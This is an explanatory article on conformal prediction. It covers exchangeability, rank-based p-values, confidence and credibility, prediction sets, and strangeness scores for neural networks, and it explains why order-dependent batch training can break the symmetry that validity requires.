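# Conformal prediction with neural networks: how exchangeability and training order decide whether p-values are valid

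## Background: guarantees for predictions and the training of a network

Conformal prediction is a statistical method that replaces the single answer of an existing learning algorithm, such as a nearest-neighbour rule or a neural network, with a set of answers that contains the correct one with a probability the user chooses in advance. A group at Royal Holloway, University of London, developed the method in the late 1990s. The probability guarantee holds for small amounts of data as well as large ones and requires no model of how the data arose. It depends on two conditions, however, and the usual way of training a neural network can violate one of them.

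A classifier is a program that assigns a label to an input, such as the digit 2 or 7 to a scanned image. Most classifiers output only a label. Vovk, Gammerman and Saunders (1999), in *Machine-Learning Applications of Algorithmic Randomness*, called such outputs "bare predictions". Their example was a classifier trained only on clear images of 2s and 7s and then given an unclear image. The classifier will return one of the two digits, and its output will look the same as it would for a clear image.

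The last layer of a neural network usually produces one non-negative number per label, and the numbers sum to one. Nothing in the network's construction ensures that a label given 0.98 has a 98% chance of being right, although it is natural to read the number that way. *h-calibration* (2025) describes a predictor as well calibrated when its probabilities match how often the events occur, and notes that modern networks, though more accurate than older shallow ones, tend to be overconfident. *Geometric Calibration and Neutral Zones for Uncertainty-Aware Multi-Class Classification* (2025) cites measurements by Guo and colleagues in which the expected calibration error, the average gap between stated confidence and observed accuracy, often exceeded 10% on standard benchmarks. Part of the cause is the training objective. According to *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026), the usual loss function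 pushes the predicted probabilities towards 1 and takes no account of the overconfidence this produces on wrong answers. In that text's example on handwritten digits, averaging over many randomly thinned copies of a network (Monte Carlo dropout) cut the calibration error by around 40%.

Two older statistical approaches to guaranteeing predictions, Bayesian methods and PAC ("probably approximately correct") bounds, were of little help. Bayesian methods assume a distribution, and their confidence values are only as reliable as that assumption. In *Transductive Confidence Machines for Pattern Recognition*, Proedrou, Nouretdinov and colleagues (2002) report experiments in which predictions with 90% Bayesian confidence were wrong 20% to 40% of the time. PAC bounds hold for any distribution but are often very loose. The same paper calculates a bound for 7,291 postal digits of about 0.17 for each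 of ten classifiers, one per digit. The total is 1.7, which is uninformative because a probability can't exceed 1.

Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2026), in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, state the aim of conformal prediction as marginal coverage. For an error rate ε that the user picks, the prediction set Γ should satisfy

$$P(y_{\text{new}} \in \Gamma) \ge 1 - \varepsilon .$$

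With ε = 0.1, the set contains the true label with probability at least 0.9. This guarantee holds even for a bad model, but the sets become large and therefore uninformative. "Marginal" means that the probability is averaged over the draw of both the training data and the new input, so the guarantee does not apply to any particular image. *Geometric Calibration* criticizes calibrated probabilities because knowing that 70% of a group of predictions are right does not identify the 30% that are wrong. The same criticism applies to coverage.

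### Bags and p-values

An example is an input together with its label, written z = (x, y). Training data reach the computer as a sequence z₁, …, zₙ. A bag, or multiset, keeps any repeated elements but ignores their order, so the different sequences 4, 3, 4, 7, 7 and 7, 7, 4, 4, 3 form the same bag. In much of the theory of conformal prediction, it matters whether a quantity depends on the sequence or only on the bag.

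A p-value measures how surprising data are under a hypothesis. Suppose the hypothesis is that a coin is fair, and ten tosses give nine heads. Under this hypothesis, every sequence of ten tosses has the same probability, 1/1024, so we cannot tell from that probability alone that this sequence is unusual. The statistician has to decide beforehand what counts as surprising, in this case a large number of heads. The p-value is then the probability, under the hypothesis, of a result at least as extreme as the one observed. Ten sequences contain exactly nine heads and one contains ten, so the p-value is 11/1024, or about 0.011.

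A p-value is valid if, when the hypothesis is true, it falls at or below any level ε with probability at most ε. Validity makes the p-value useful because someone who rejects the hypothesis whenever the p-value is 0.05 or less will reject a true hypothesis at most 5% of the time. The probability can be lower than ε, as the coin example shows. Eight or more heads has probability 56/1024, about 0.055, so at ε = 0.05 only nine or ten heads give a low enough p-value, and the probability of that is 0.011. The p-value is not the probability that the coin is fair.

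Conformal prediction uses p-values computed from ranks. Suppose a baker has weighed nineteen loaves and takes a twentieth from the oven. If nothing sets the twentieth apart from the others, it is equally likely to have any rank by weight. Ignoring ties, it is the heaviest with probability 1/20 and among the three heaviest with probability 3/20, so its rank from the top divided by 20 is a valid p-value for testing whether it is too heavy. The baker doesn't need to know how the weights of loaves vary. A conformal p-value has the same form but uses a measure of oddness instead of weight. It is the share of all examples, including the new one, that are at least as odd as the new one. With nineteen old examples, the p-value can't be lower than 0.05, no matter how odd the new one is.

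### Exchangeability

Random variables z₁, …, z_N are exchangeable if they have the same joint distribution in every order. *A Tutorial on Conformal Prediction* (Shafer and Vovk, 2008) illustrates this with tiles. Joe writes the observed values on tiles, shakes them in a bag and hands the bag to Bill, who can see the values but not their original order. If the values are 3, 4, 4, 7 and 7, there are 30 distinct arrangements. Under exchangeability, each arrangement has probability 1/30 for Bill, and the probability that the last value was a 4 is 2/5.

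Independent draws from one distribution are always exchangeable, because their joint probability is a product, which does not depend on the order of its factors. But exchangeable draws need not be independent. An example is drawing two balls without replacement from an urn of three red balls and two black ones. The draws are not independent, because the chance that the second ball is red is 2/4 if the first was red and 3/4 if it was black. They are still exchangeable, because red then black has probability 3/5 × 2/4 = 3/10, and black then red has the same probability, 2/5 × 3/4 = 3/10.

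For two tosses that come out heads (H) or tails (T), exchangeability demands only that HT and TH be equally likely. Shafer and Vovk give three distributions that meet the demand:

| How the two results arise | HH | HT | TH | TT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent tosses of a coin with 90% heads | 0.81 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.01 |
| Two tosses of one coin, picked at random from a 90% and a 10% coin | 0.41 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.41 |
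| Results that tend to differ, as in the urn | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.10 |

No mixture of independent tosses can produce the last row. Such cases arise only for finite sequences. By de Finetti's theorem, every infinite exchangeable sequence behaves as if someone had first picked a distribution at random and then drawn every term independently from it. Real data sets are finite, and a finite exchangeable sequence can be far from any mixture of independent draws. Vovk (2025), in *Randomness, exchangeability, and conformal prediction*, gives the example of a random shuffle of the numbers 1 to N. The shuffle is exchangeable, but for N = 10, independent draws from even the most favourable distribution would yield each number exactly once with a probability of only about 0.04%.

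Conformal prediction needs only exchangeability, a weaker assumption than the independence mostly assumed in machine learning. Vovk credits Nouretdinov, V'yugin and Gammerman with proving that assuming independence would allow only limited improvement on conformal prediction.

### How a network is trained

A neural network is a function with many adjustable coefficients, called weights. Training adjusts the weights to make a loss small. The loss ℓ(w; z) measures how badly the network with weights w predicts the label of example z. No formula gives the best weights directly, so training corrects them in small steps.

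The starting weights are random numbers. If they were all equal, the units within a layer would compute the same thing, receive the same corrections and remain copies of one another. The training program then takes a small batch B of examples, often a few dozen or a few hundred, and computes the gradient of the average loss on that batch, which is the direction in which the loss rises fastest. It moves the weights a little way in the opposite direction:

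$$w \leftarrow w - \eta \cdot \frac{1}{|B|} \sum_{z \in B} \nabla \ell(w; z),$$

where the learning rate η sets the length of the step. The next batch follows, and so on through the data. One complete pass is an epoch. Training usually takes many epochs, and programs commonly reshuffle the examples before each of them so that the batches differ from pass to pass.

The order of examples within a batch makes no difference, because the formula adds up their gradients, but the order across batches matters, because each step starts from the weights that the previous step produced. Consider a network with a single weight, two examples that are just the numbers 4 and 8, and a rule that moves the weight halfway towards the current example. Starting from 0, the order 4, 8 takes the weight to 2 and then to 5, while the order 8, 4 takes it to 4 and leaves it there. Starting from 8, the order 4, 8 ends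 at 7. Longer training with shrinking steps would bring all three runs close to 6, the average. The loss of a real network, however, has many low points, and runs that differ only in their starting weights or in the order of the examples generally end in different places. Older methods often don't depend on order or starting weights. For example, Shafer and Vovk remark that the coefficients of the least-squares line through a set of points depend only on the bag.

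The random choices come from a pseudo-random number generator, a program that turns a starting number, the seed, into a long list of numbers that look random. The same seed gives the same list, so a fixed seed will usually reproduce a training run on the same software and hardware. The result can still depend on how the examples are ordered in the file, because a shuffle is an instruction about positions, such as "take the 17th example first, then the 3rd". With that seed, whichever example is stored in position 17 goes first. Drawing a new seed at random for each run makes every training order equally likely however the file is arranged, but the result then changes from run to run.

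### Prediction as a test of randomness

The Royal Holloway method grew out of work on what makes a single sequence random. Andrei Kolmogorov proposed a definition in 1965, and Per Martin-Löf recast it in terms of tests a year later. *Hedging Predictions in Machine Learning* (Gammerman and Vovk, 2008) describes such a test as a function that gives every finite sequence of examples a number between 0 and 1, called its randomness level. When the examples are drawn independently from the same distribution, whatever it is, the level must be at or below ε with probability at most ε, which is the validity condition for a p-value. A program must also be able to approximate the level from above, though it may run forever. Martin-Löf proved that there is a universal test, whose levels are at most a constant factor larger than those of any other test.

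Vladimir Vovk, a former student of Kolmogorov in Moscow, moved to Britain in 1996 to join the machine-learning group that Alexander Gammerman was building at Royal Holloway. Vladimir Vapnik, known for the support vector machine, worked there part-time. Vovk recalls that he had not taken the assumption of independent draws seriously until he heard Vapnik rely on it without mentioning it. Their discussions that summer led to a way of using Kolmogorov's theory for prediction. The method tries each candidate label for the new input in turn, appends the input with that label to the training sequence, and tests whether the completed sequence looks random, since a wrong label tends to make it look less so.

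No computer can run the universal test, so researchers looked for weaker tests that were computable and still valid. A support vector machine separates two classes by the boundary with the widest margin, and only some of the examples, the support vectors, determine that boundary. *Learning by Transduction* (Gammerman, Vovk and Vapnik, 1998) treated the support vectors as the odd examples. If 5% of the examples in a completed sequence are support vectors and the new example is one of them, then either the candidate label is wrong or an event of probability 5% has occurred. They trained on 800 postal images of 2s and 7s and tested on 100 more. Their algorithm made five errors and an ordinary support vector machine made one, so they used the ordinary machine to make predictions and the new method to attach a confidence.

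Saunders, Gammerman and Vovk (1999), in *Transduction with Confidence and Credibility*, replaced the yes-or-no mark with a number. The machine calculates a coefficient for each example, larger when the example is harder to fit, and the rank of the new example's coefficient gives a p-value. With enough data, this closed the accuracy gap with the standard machine. With 200 training digits, the method made 186 errors in 20,000 trials, compared with 191 for the standard machine. With 20 training digits, it made 640 errors, compared with 522. Vovk regards the 1998 version as a primitive form and the 1999 paper on algorithmic randomness as the one that introduced conformal prediction proper. He dates the first public announcement to Gammerman's inaugural lecture, *Machine Learning: Progress and Prospects*, in December 1997, although the 1998 paper cites a technical report of that title from December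 1996.

The higher an example's strangeness score, the worse it fits the other examples. Saunders and colleagues used the term "strangeness", and Proedrou and colleagues kept it in 2002. "Nonconformity" has since replaced it, and the 2020 review *Conformal Prediction* treats the two terms as synonyms.

The p-values are valid if two requirements are met. First, the training examples and the new example, with its true label, must be exchangeable. Gammerman and colleagues noted in 1998 that they had used no stronger assumption about the data. Second, under Gammerman and Vovk's definition of the score, swapping two examples in the sequence must swap their scores and leave all the other scores unchanged. Papadopoulos (2008) points out in *Inductive Conformal Prediction* that even a score of 1 for every example gives valid p-values, though they all equal 1 and are useless. Support vector machines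 meet the second requirement because, as Gammerman and colleagues proved, their optimisation problem has a single solution whenever both classes are present, and that solution does not depend on the order of the examples. Training a network in batches comes with no such proof, and an example's score may depend on its position in the sequence.

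## From strangeness scores to p-values, confidence and credibility

The original method, full conformal prediction, starts from n labelled examples, a new input x whose label is unknown, and a finite list of possible labels. It takes each candidate label y in turn and does the following:

1. Add the new input to the data with the candidate label, as example z_{n+1} = (x, y).
2. Compute a strangeness score α_i for each of the n + 1 examples, the new one included.
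3. Compute the p-value of the candidate label, which is the share of examples at least as strange as the new one (i runs over all n + 1 examples):

$$p(y) = \frac{\#\{i : \alpha_i \ge \alpha_{n+1}\}}{n+1} .$$

4. Take the new example out again and go on to the next label.

Angelopoulos and colleagues explain why the model is trained on the new example, even with a label that is probably wrong. If the model were trained only on the n old examples, it would usually have smaller errors on them than on the new one, because it had already fitted them. The new example would then tend to look strange even with its true label. Adding it to the training data treats it the same way as the old examples. The p-value of the true label is then valid if the data are exchangeable and the score is symmetric, meaning that it does not change when the training examples are reordered. The p-values of wrong labels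 have no guarantee, but coverage doesn't depend on them.

### Single-fit and leave-one-out scoring

Most strangeness scores measure how badly a trained model predicts an example. Single-fit scoring trains one model on all n + 1 examples and uses it to score each one. Leave-one-out scoring trains a separate model for each example, on the other n, and scores the example with that model. *Approximating Full Conformal Prediction at Scale via Influence Functions* (Abad, Bhatt and colleagues, 2022) uses the older names "ordinary" and "deleted" for the two schemes. Single-fit scoring takes one training run per candidate label, and leave-one-out scoring takes n + 1. With 7,291 training images and ten digits, classifying one new image takes 10 runs with single-fit scoring and 72,920 with leave-one-out scoring.

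Sometimes it makes no difference whether an example is compared with a set that includes it. If the examples are numbers and the score is the distance from their average, Shafer and Vovk show that including an example in its own average shrinks every distance by the same factor, so the ranks and p-values stay the same.

Single-fit scoring can cause serious problems for flexible models. With a nearest-neighbour rule, every example's nearest neighbour would be itself, at distance zero. All examples would fit perfectly, including the new one with a wrong label, and every p-value would be 1. A network large enough to memorise its training data has a similar problem, because it can also memorise the wrong candidate label. Abad and colleagues describe single-fit scoring as faster but generally less efficient, which in this field means it tends to produce larger prediction sets.

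### A worked example

Suppose three examples of class A lie at positions 1, 2 and 4 on a line, and three of class B lie at 9, 11 and 12. A suitable score, which Shafer and Vovk also use, is the distance to the nearest example of the same class divided by the distance to the nearest example of the other class. An example does not count as its own neighbour, so this is leave-one-out scoring, although a nearest-neighbour rule needs no training. For a new input at 5, the scores are:

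| Position | Class | Score if the new input is an A | Score if the new input is a B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 1/8 = 0.13 | 1/4 = 0.25 |
| 2 | A | 1/7 = 0.14 | 1/3 = 0.33 |
| 4 | A | 1/5 = 0.20 | 2/1 = 2.00 |
| 9 | B | 2/4 = 0.50 | 2/5 = 0.40 |
| 11 | B | 1/6 = 0.17 | 1/7 = 0.14 |
| 12 | B | 1/7 = 0.14 | 1/8 = 0.13 |
| 5 | new | 1/4 = 0.25 | 4/1 = 4.00 |

The candidate label also changes the scores of old examples. The A at position 4 scores 0.20 when the new input is another A and 2.00 when it is a B one step away, so the whole calculation has to be repeated for each label.

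With label A, two of the seven scores are at least 0.25, those of the example at 9 and the new example itself, so p(A) = 2/7. With label B, the new example has the highest score, so p(B) = 1/7. The method predicts A, the label with the largest p-value. The prediction's confidence is one minus the second-largest p-value, or 6/7 (about 0.86), and its credibility is the largest p-value, 2/7 (about 0.29).

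If the new input is 100 instead, the six old examples have scores of at most 0.4 whichever label the new example gets. The new example scores 96/88 = 1.09 as an A and 88/96 = 0.92 as a B, so it is the strangest either way and both p-values are 1/7. Confidence is still 6/7, but credibility drops to 1/7. Because the p-values are equal, they no longer determine which label to predict. Papadopoulos's algorithm for networks predicts the label with the smallest strangeness score, which here would be B.

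No p-value here can be lower than 1/7, because the new example always counts as at least as strange as itself. In general, the smallest possible p-value is 1/(n + 1), so the highest possible confidence is n/(n + 1). Counting only the old examples would remove this floor, but the p-value would then be zero whenever the new example was the strangest of the n + 1. Without ties, this happens to a new example with its true label with probability 1/(n + 1), and the user would then reject the true label at every level, however small. Statisticians used to leave out the same "+1" in permutation tests, and Angelopoulos and colleagues cite work that found extreme violations of the promised error rate in small samples.

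### What confidence and credibility measure

Confidence is high when every label other than the predicted one fits the data badly. Credibility is low when even the predicted label fits badly, so something may be wrong with the input or the training data. For the input at 5, label B fits badly and label A fits tolerably. For the input at 100, both labels rank as badly as B did at 5.

Gammerman and Vovk give an example from a set of handwritten postal digits. For one image of a 6, the largest p-value was 1.43%, for the digit 4, and the second largest was 1.07%, for the digit 2. The method therefore incorrectly predicted 4, with a high confidence of 98.93% but a low credibility of 1.43%. For another 6, the correct digit had a p-value of 100% and no other digit had more than 0.11%. Gammerman and Vovk advise trusting a prediction only if its confidence is close to 100% and its credibility is not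 below about 5%.

Low credibility is rare when the data are exchangeable. Credibility is the largest of the p-values, so it can't be smaller than the p-value of the true label, which is at or below ε with probability at most ε. An input therefore has at most a 1% chance of getting a credibility of 1% or less. If such low values are much more common than that, the new inputs probably differ from the training data. For example, they might be letters when the program was trained on digits.

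What counts as strange depends on the score, however. Shafer and Vovk took a random sample of 25 iris flowers of two species, setosa and versicolor, and predicted the species of the last one from the length of its sepal, a leaf-like part beneath the petals. The flower was a versicolor, and its sepal was the longest in the sample. They tried three scores:

| Score | p(setosa) | p(versicolor) | Confidence | Credibility |
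|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ratio of nearest-neighbour distances | 0.08 | 0.32 | 92% | 32% |
| Distance from the species average | 0.04 | 0.08 | 96% | 8% |
| Position relative to a band separating the species | 0.08 | 1.00 | 92% | 100% |

All three scores led to the right species with similar confidence, but credibility ranged from 8% to 100%. The flower is far from both species averages. It is also well beyond the separating band, on the versicolor side, but the band score doesn't measure how far beyond. A high credibility therefore shows only that an input is ordinary in the respect that the score measures.

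### Is confidence a probability?

Validity covers only a significance level that the user fixed before seeing the examples, so a confidence of 99% does not guarantee a 99% chance that the prediction is right. Papadopoulos presents an argument for reading it that way, in which the user takes the second-largest p-value as the significance level and rejects all labels except the predicted one. Papadopoulos adds that the argument is informal, because this level depends on the observed examples.

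The input at 100 shows that the reading can't be right in general. Both labels have the same p-value, so whichever one the method predicted would receive a confidence of 6/7, but two mutually exclusive labels can't both have a probability of 6/7.

Gammerman and Vovk give a version that does hold for a level fixed in advance, say 1%. If a prediction has a confidence of at least 99% and is wrong, the true label's p-value is at most 1%, which happens with probability at most 1%. So the probability that a prediction is both this confident and wrong is at most 1%. The share of confident predictions that are wrong can be higher: if only 2% of inputs received this much confidence, half of those predictions could be wrong without breaking the guarantee.

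Statisticians have the same problem with p-values outside conformal prediction. *Statistically Valid Post-Training Hyperparameter Selection* (2026) says that p-values don't support the common habit of reporting whichever of the levels 0.05, 0.01 and 0.001 a result just passes. According to *E-Values Expand the Scope of Conformal Prediction* (2025), a p-value P allows the level to be chosen after seeing the result only if the average of 1/P is at most 1 when the hypothesis is true. Conformal p-values do not meet this condition. With seven examples and no ties, the p-value of the true label is equally likely to be 1/7, 2/7 and so on up to 1, so the average of 1/P is 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/7, or about 2.6. With the 7,292 examples of the postal data, it is about 9.5.

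The alternative proposed in that paper is the e-value, a non-negative number whose average is at most 1 when the hypothesis is true, so its reciprocal meets the condition by definition. With e-values, a user can decide how many labels the prediction set may contain and let the data determine the level. The guarantee then limits the error relative to that level only on average.

### Prediction sets and empty sets

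A user who can settle on a level in advance doesn't need confidence and credibility. The method can instead report the prediction set, which contains every candidate label whose p-value exceeds ε:

$$\Gamma^{\varepsilon} = \{\, y : p(y) > \varepsilon \,\} .$$

For the input at 5, the prediction set is {A, B} when ε is below 1/7, {A} when ε is at least 1/7 but below 2/7, and empty when ε is 2/7 or more. With only six training examples, the set at the conventional ε = 0.05 always contains both labels. Rejecting a label requires at least 19 training examples at ε = 0.05 and at least 99 at ε = 0.01.

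Credibility is the smallest ε at which the prediction set is empty. Gammerman and Vovk define confidence as the largest 1 − ε for which the set has at most one label. "At most" matters because the set can go straight from two labels to none, as it does for the input at 100 when ε reaches 1/7.

A user can learn more from prediction sets at several significance levels than from a single set. Gammerman and Vovk computed p-values for nine possible diagnoses of a patient with acute abdominal pain. At ε = 0.10 the set contained only dyspepsia, the correct diagnosis. At 0.05 it also contained cholecystitis, an inflammation of the gallbladder, and at 0.01 it contained five diagnoses, including appendicitis. A doctor might treat the patient for dyspepsia and still want to rule out appendicitis.

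An empty set is always an error, because the input does have a label. But the user sees this error immediately and can take it as a warning that the input is unusual at the chosen level. For problems with two possible labels, *Classification with Reject Option* (Hallberg Szabadváry, Löfström and colleagues, 2025) treats both empty sets and two-label sets as refusals to predict. It calls an empty set a "novelty rejection", because neither label fits, and a two-label set an "ambiguity rejection", because both do.

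Empty sets also appear when ε is larger than the model's error rate. Papadopoulos tested a network that mislabelled only 0.04% of records of conditions in a space shuttle. He used split conformal prediction, which trains on one part of the data and computes p-values on another. At ε = 0.10, 89.08% of the sets contained one label and 10.92% were empty. The error rate was also 10.92%, so the empty sets were the only errors. At ε = 0.01, only 0.77% were empty. A user who gets many empty sets from a good model can get fewer by choosing a smaller ε.

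The error rate among single-label sets is usually not ε, even though these are the predictions people act on. With two possible labels, an empty set is always wrong and a two-label set is always right. If the overall error rate is exactly ε, Hallberg Szabadváry and colleagues derive

$$P(\text{error} \mid \text{one label}) = \frac{\varepsilon - P(\text{empty})}{P(\text{one label})} .$$

Suppose ε = 0.05, no sets are empty and a quarter of them contain one label. The other three quarters contain both labels and can't be wrong, so all the errors fall on the single-label sets, and 20% of those are wrong.

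### Scores for neural networks

A network for classification has one output per label, usually between 0 and 1. Write o_j for the output for label j. Papadopoulos suggests two strangeness scores for an example with label y. One is the highest output for any other label minus the output for y:

$$\alpha = \max_{j \ne y} o_j - o_y .$$

If the outputs for three labels are 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, the scores are −0.5, 0.5 and 0.6. A negative score means that the network itself would choose that label. The other score is a ratio,

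$$\alpha = \frac{\max_{j \ne y} o_j}{o_y + \gamma} ,$$

where the user sets the parameter γ ≥ 0. A larger γ makes the score less sensitive to small changes in o_y and gives more influence to the competing output.

Only the ranking of the scores affects the p-values, so γ matters when it changes which of two examples is stranger. Suppose one example has an output of 0.01 for its own label and 0.50 for the strongest competitor, while another has 0.05 and 0.95. With γ = 0 the ratios are 50 and 19, so the first example is stranger. With γ = 1 they are about 0.50 and 0.90, so the second is stranger. In Papadopoulos's experiments, the difference and the ratio gave similar results. On satellite images with six soil types, at ε = 0.01, one score gave a single label for 61% of the images and the other for 62%.

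Both scores depend only on the network's outputs. If the network outputs 0.99 for the digit 7 on a photograph of a cat, the score for 7 will be low and the credibility will probably be high.

When the label is a number, such as a temperature, the usual score is the absolute residual, the distance |y − ŷ| between the label y and the model's prediction ŷ. In *Reliable Prediction Intervals with Regression Neural Networks*, Papadopoulos and Haralambous (2023) also use a normalised version, which divides the residual by a quantity that is larger where they expect the network to be less accurate, so that harder inputs get wider intervals. Confidence isn't useful for numerical labels. Gammerman and Vovk point out that it will typically be zero, since a number right next to the best candidate fits about equally well. The method therefore reports a set of labels, usually an interval.

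A computer can't try every real number as a candidate label, but for simple models algebra can give the prediction set directly. Shafer and Vovk take nineteen whole numbers between 10 and 22, with a sum of 314, and predict the twentieth. Their score is the distance from the average of all twenty. At ε = 0.05, a candidate z stays in the set unless it is farther from that average than every other number. This gives 10 ≤ z ≤ 23.8, so the set contains the whole numbers from 10 to 23. The classical interval, which assumes a normal distribution, runs from 10 to 24. Networks have no such formula, because each new candidate label changes the trained weights and therefore all the residuals.

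### Breaking ties at random

The p-values so far move in steps of 1/(n + 1), and ties between scores push them up, because every tied example counts as at least as strange as the new one. Their error rate can therefore be well below ε. Randomised tie-breaking, or smoothing, counts only a random fraction τ of the tied examples:

$$p(y) = \frac{\#\{i : \alpha_i > \alpha_{n+1}\} + \tau \, \#\{i : \alpha_i = \alpha_{n+1}\}}{n+1} ,$$

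where τ comes from the uniform distribution on [0, 1], independently of the data. In the definition that Hallberg Szabadváry and colleagues use, one τ serves all candidate labels of an input.

The new example always ties with itself, so smoothing changes the p-value even when all the scores differ. For the input at 5, p(A) becomes (1 + τ)/7, which lies between 1/7 and 2/7, and p(B) becomes τ/7, which lies between 0 and 1/7. For the true label, the random fraction τ fills the gaps between the possible unsmoothed p-values, so the smoothed p-value is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, and the probability of an error is exactly ε rather than at most ε.

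Because smoothing is random, two runs on the same data can give different prediction sets. A smoothed p-value is never larger than the ordinary one, so smoothing can only add errors, up to the rate the user has accepted. If no two examples have the same strangeness score, smoothing lowers a p-value by at most 1/(n + 1), which hardly matters for large data sets.

### Valid p-values can be useless

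With Papadopoulos's constant score, every label has a p-value of 1, so credibility is 100%, confidence is 0%, and the predicted label is a random choice. The prediction set contains every label at any ε below 1, so it is never wrong. With smoothing, the p-value of every label equals τ. At ε = 0.05, the set then contains all labels 95% of the time and none 5% of the time, so its coverage is exactly 95% even though it gives no information about the input.

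Users therefore have to judge a score by how informative its sets are. Shafer and Vovk did this for their three iris scores by drawing 1,000 random samples of 25 flowers and predicting the last flower in each at ε = 0.08. The nearest-neighbour ratio gave a single, correct species 164 times, the separating band 195 times and the distance from the species average 441 times. The other two scores produced many ties, so their sets often contained both species when one would have been enough. The species average also made the most errors, 82 compared with 41 for the nearest-neighbour ratio and 43 for the separating band, but 82 is about what ε = 0.08 allows. Of those 82 errors, 49 were empty sets, which could not mislead anyone. The other 33 were wrong single-species predictions, compared with 32 for the nearest-neighbour ratio and 42 for the separating band.

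## Why the p-values are valid

The p-value of the true label is a rank divided by n + 1, like the baker's p-value for the twentieth loaf. When the examples are exchangeable and the score is symmetric, the scores are exchangeable too. The last score is then equally likely to have any rank, which makes the p-value valid. This guarantee covers only the true label, so in the proof z_{n+1} is the new input with its true label.

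### Counting the ranks

Suppose the scores α₁, …, α_{n+1} are exchangeable, and we know the bag of scores but not their order. Every arrangement is then equally likely, so the new example's score is equally likely to be any of the n + 1 entries in the bag.

The p-value is at or below k/(n + 1) exactly when at most k entries, counting the new score itself, are at least as large as the new score. Call an entry extreme if at most k entries, itself included, are at least as large as it is. To count the extreme entries, take the smallest of them. All the others are at least as large as this one, and at most k entries are, so the bag contains at most k extreme entries. The new score is one of them with probability at most k/(n + 1):

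$$P\left(p \le \frac{k}{n+1}\right) \le \frac{k}{n+1} .$$

Since the bound holds for every bag, it also holds on average over all bags. The p-value is a multiple of 1/(n + 1), so if ε is not such a multiple, the bound applies with ε rounded down to the nearest one. With 24 training examples and ε = 0.05, an error requires a p-value of 1/25, which has probability at most 4%.

Without ties, exactly k entries are extreme and the bound is an equality. Ties can only lower the probability of an error. Take a bag with the scores 5, 3, 3 and 1:

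| Score of the new example | Probability | p-value | Smoothed p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1/4 | 1/4 | evenly spread from 0 to 1/4 |
| 3 | 1/2 | 3/4 | evenly spread from 1/4 to 3/4 |
| 1 | 1/4 | 1 | evenly spread from 3/4 to 1 |

No arrangement gives a p-value of 1/2, so the probability of a p-value of at most 1/2 is only 1/4. The last column shows why smoothing makes the error rate exact. Each group of tied scores covers a part of the interval from 0 to 1 whose length equals the group's probability, so the smoothed p-value is uniform over the interval.

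In *Exchangeability, Conformal Prediction, and Rank Tests*, Kuchibhotla (2020) breaks ties differently, by adding a tiny random number to every score. All (n + 1)! rankings of the scores are then equally likely, whatever the distribution of the data, and coverage exceeds the target 1 − ε by at most 1/(n + 1).

### From exchangeable examples to exchangeable scores

The counting argument needs exchangeable scores, but the assumption is about examples. Write S for the procedure that turns a sequence z of n + 1 examples into a sequence α of n + 1 scores, and π for any reordering. The condition on the score is

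$$S(\pi z) = \pi S(z) .$$

This is Gammerman and Vovk's requirement about swapping two examples, written for any reordering: each example takes its score along wherever it goes. The proof is then one line, in which the last equality sign with a d means "has the same distribution as":

$$\pi \alpha = \pi S(z) = S(\pi z) \overset{d}{=} S(z) = \alpha .$$

The step from πS(z) to S(πz) uses the symmetry of the score, and the step from S(πz) to S(z) uses the exchangeability of the examples. Together they show that the scores have the same distribution in every order. The proof uses symmetry only in the first step, but without it the proof fails even if the examples are exchangeable.

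Suppose the examples are the numbers 1, 2 and 6, in random order, and each number's score is its distance from the average of the other two. Whatever the order, the 1 scores 3, the 2 scores 1.5 and the 6 scores 4.5. The p-value is 1/3 only when the 6 comes last, which happens with probability 1/3.

Now change the score to the distance from the average of the two old numbers, without the new one:

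| New number | Average of the old ones | Scores of the old ones | Score of the new one | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 2 and 2 | 3 | 1/3 |
| 2 | 3.5 | 2.5 and 2.5 | 1.5 | 1 |
| 6 | 1.5 | 0.5 and 0.5 | 4.5 | 1/3 |

The p-value is now 1/3 with probability 2/3, twice the limit for a valid p-value. Swapping the two old numbers still only swaps their scores, but swapping an old number with the new one changes the average and therefore all three scores. A score for full conformal prediction therefore has to be symmetric in all n + 1 examples.

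The second score is a variation on a counterexample by Kuchibhotla, which subtracts the average of all numbers but the last from every number. The resulting differences are not exchangeable in general, but their ranks are still uniform because subtracting the same amount from every number doesn't change their order. The p-values become invalid only when the differences are replaced by their absolute values. Exchangeable scores are therefore sufficient for valid p-values, but not necessary.

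A theorem that Kuchibhotla takes from Dean and Verducci (1990) covers transformations in general, including those that produce fewer outputs than they had inputs. A transformation G preserves exchangeability if, for every reordering π₁ of its outputs, there is a reordering π₂ of its inputs such that

$$\pi_1 G(w) = G(\pi_2 w) \quad \text{for all } w .$$

Subtracting the average of all the numbers from each of them passes this test with π₂ = π₁. So does outputting only the first three numbers, each minus the average of the rest, because reordering those three inputs and leaving the rest in place reorders the outputs in the same way. Split conformal prediction relies on this second case. Kuchibhotla proved only a slightly weaker converse, that if G preserves exchangeability for every distribution, a suitable π₂ exists for each w but may differ between values of w. For linear transformations,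 passing the test is both necessary and sufficient for preserving exchangeability.

### Why the score is a function of a bag

Shafer and Vovk build the symmetry into their definition. Their score, written A(B, z), compares a single example z with a bag B and is higher the less z resembles the bag's members. The i-th example gets the score

$$\alpha_i = A(\text{bag of all } n+1 \text{ examples without } z_i,\; z_i) .$$

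A bag has no order, so reordering the examples can't change their scores. The definition also allows a shorter proof, which reveals the bag of examples instead of the bag of scores. Under exchangeability, each example in the bag is equally likely to be the new one, and the bag alone determines the score each would get. If the scores depended on order, the bag would not determine them, and there would be no fixed list in which to rank the new example's score.

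The score can be any real-valued function, even a poor measure of strangeness, as long as its first argument is a bag, which is a collection without an order. Introductions to the method often state only that any function can serve as the score. Shafer and Vovk write that the algorithm gives valid regions "using any real-valued function A(B, z)", where B is the bag. A network trained in batches gives a score that depends on the order of the examples, so this statement does not automatically cover it, even though Shafer and Vovk list neural networks among the methods that conformal prediction can use. They do note that some implementations of support vector machines use the order of the examples and so fail to treat them symmetrically, which randomly reordering the examples beforehand can correct.

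The common term "training set" doesn't show whether a predictor depends on the order of its training examples. Vovk (2025) remarks in *Set and functional prediction* that the term is justified only for predictors that ignore this order, and that "training bag" would be more accurate.

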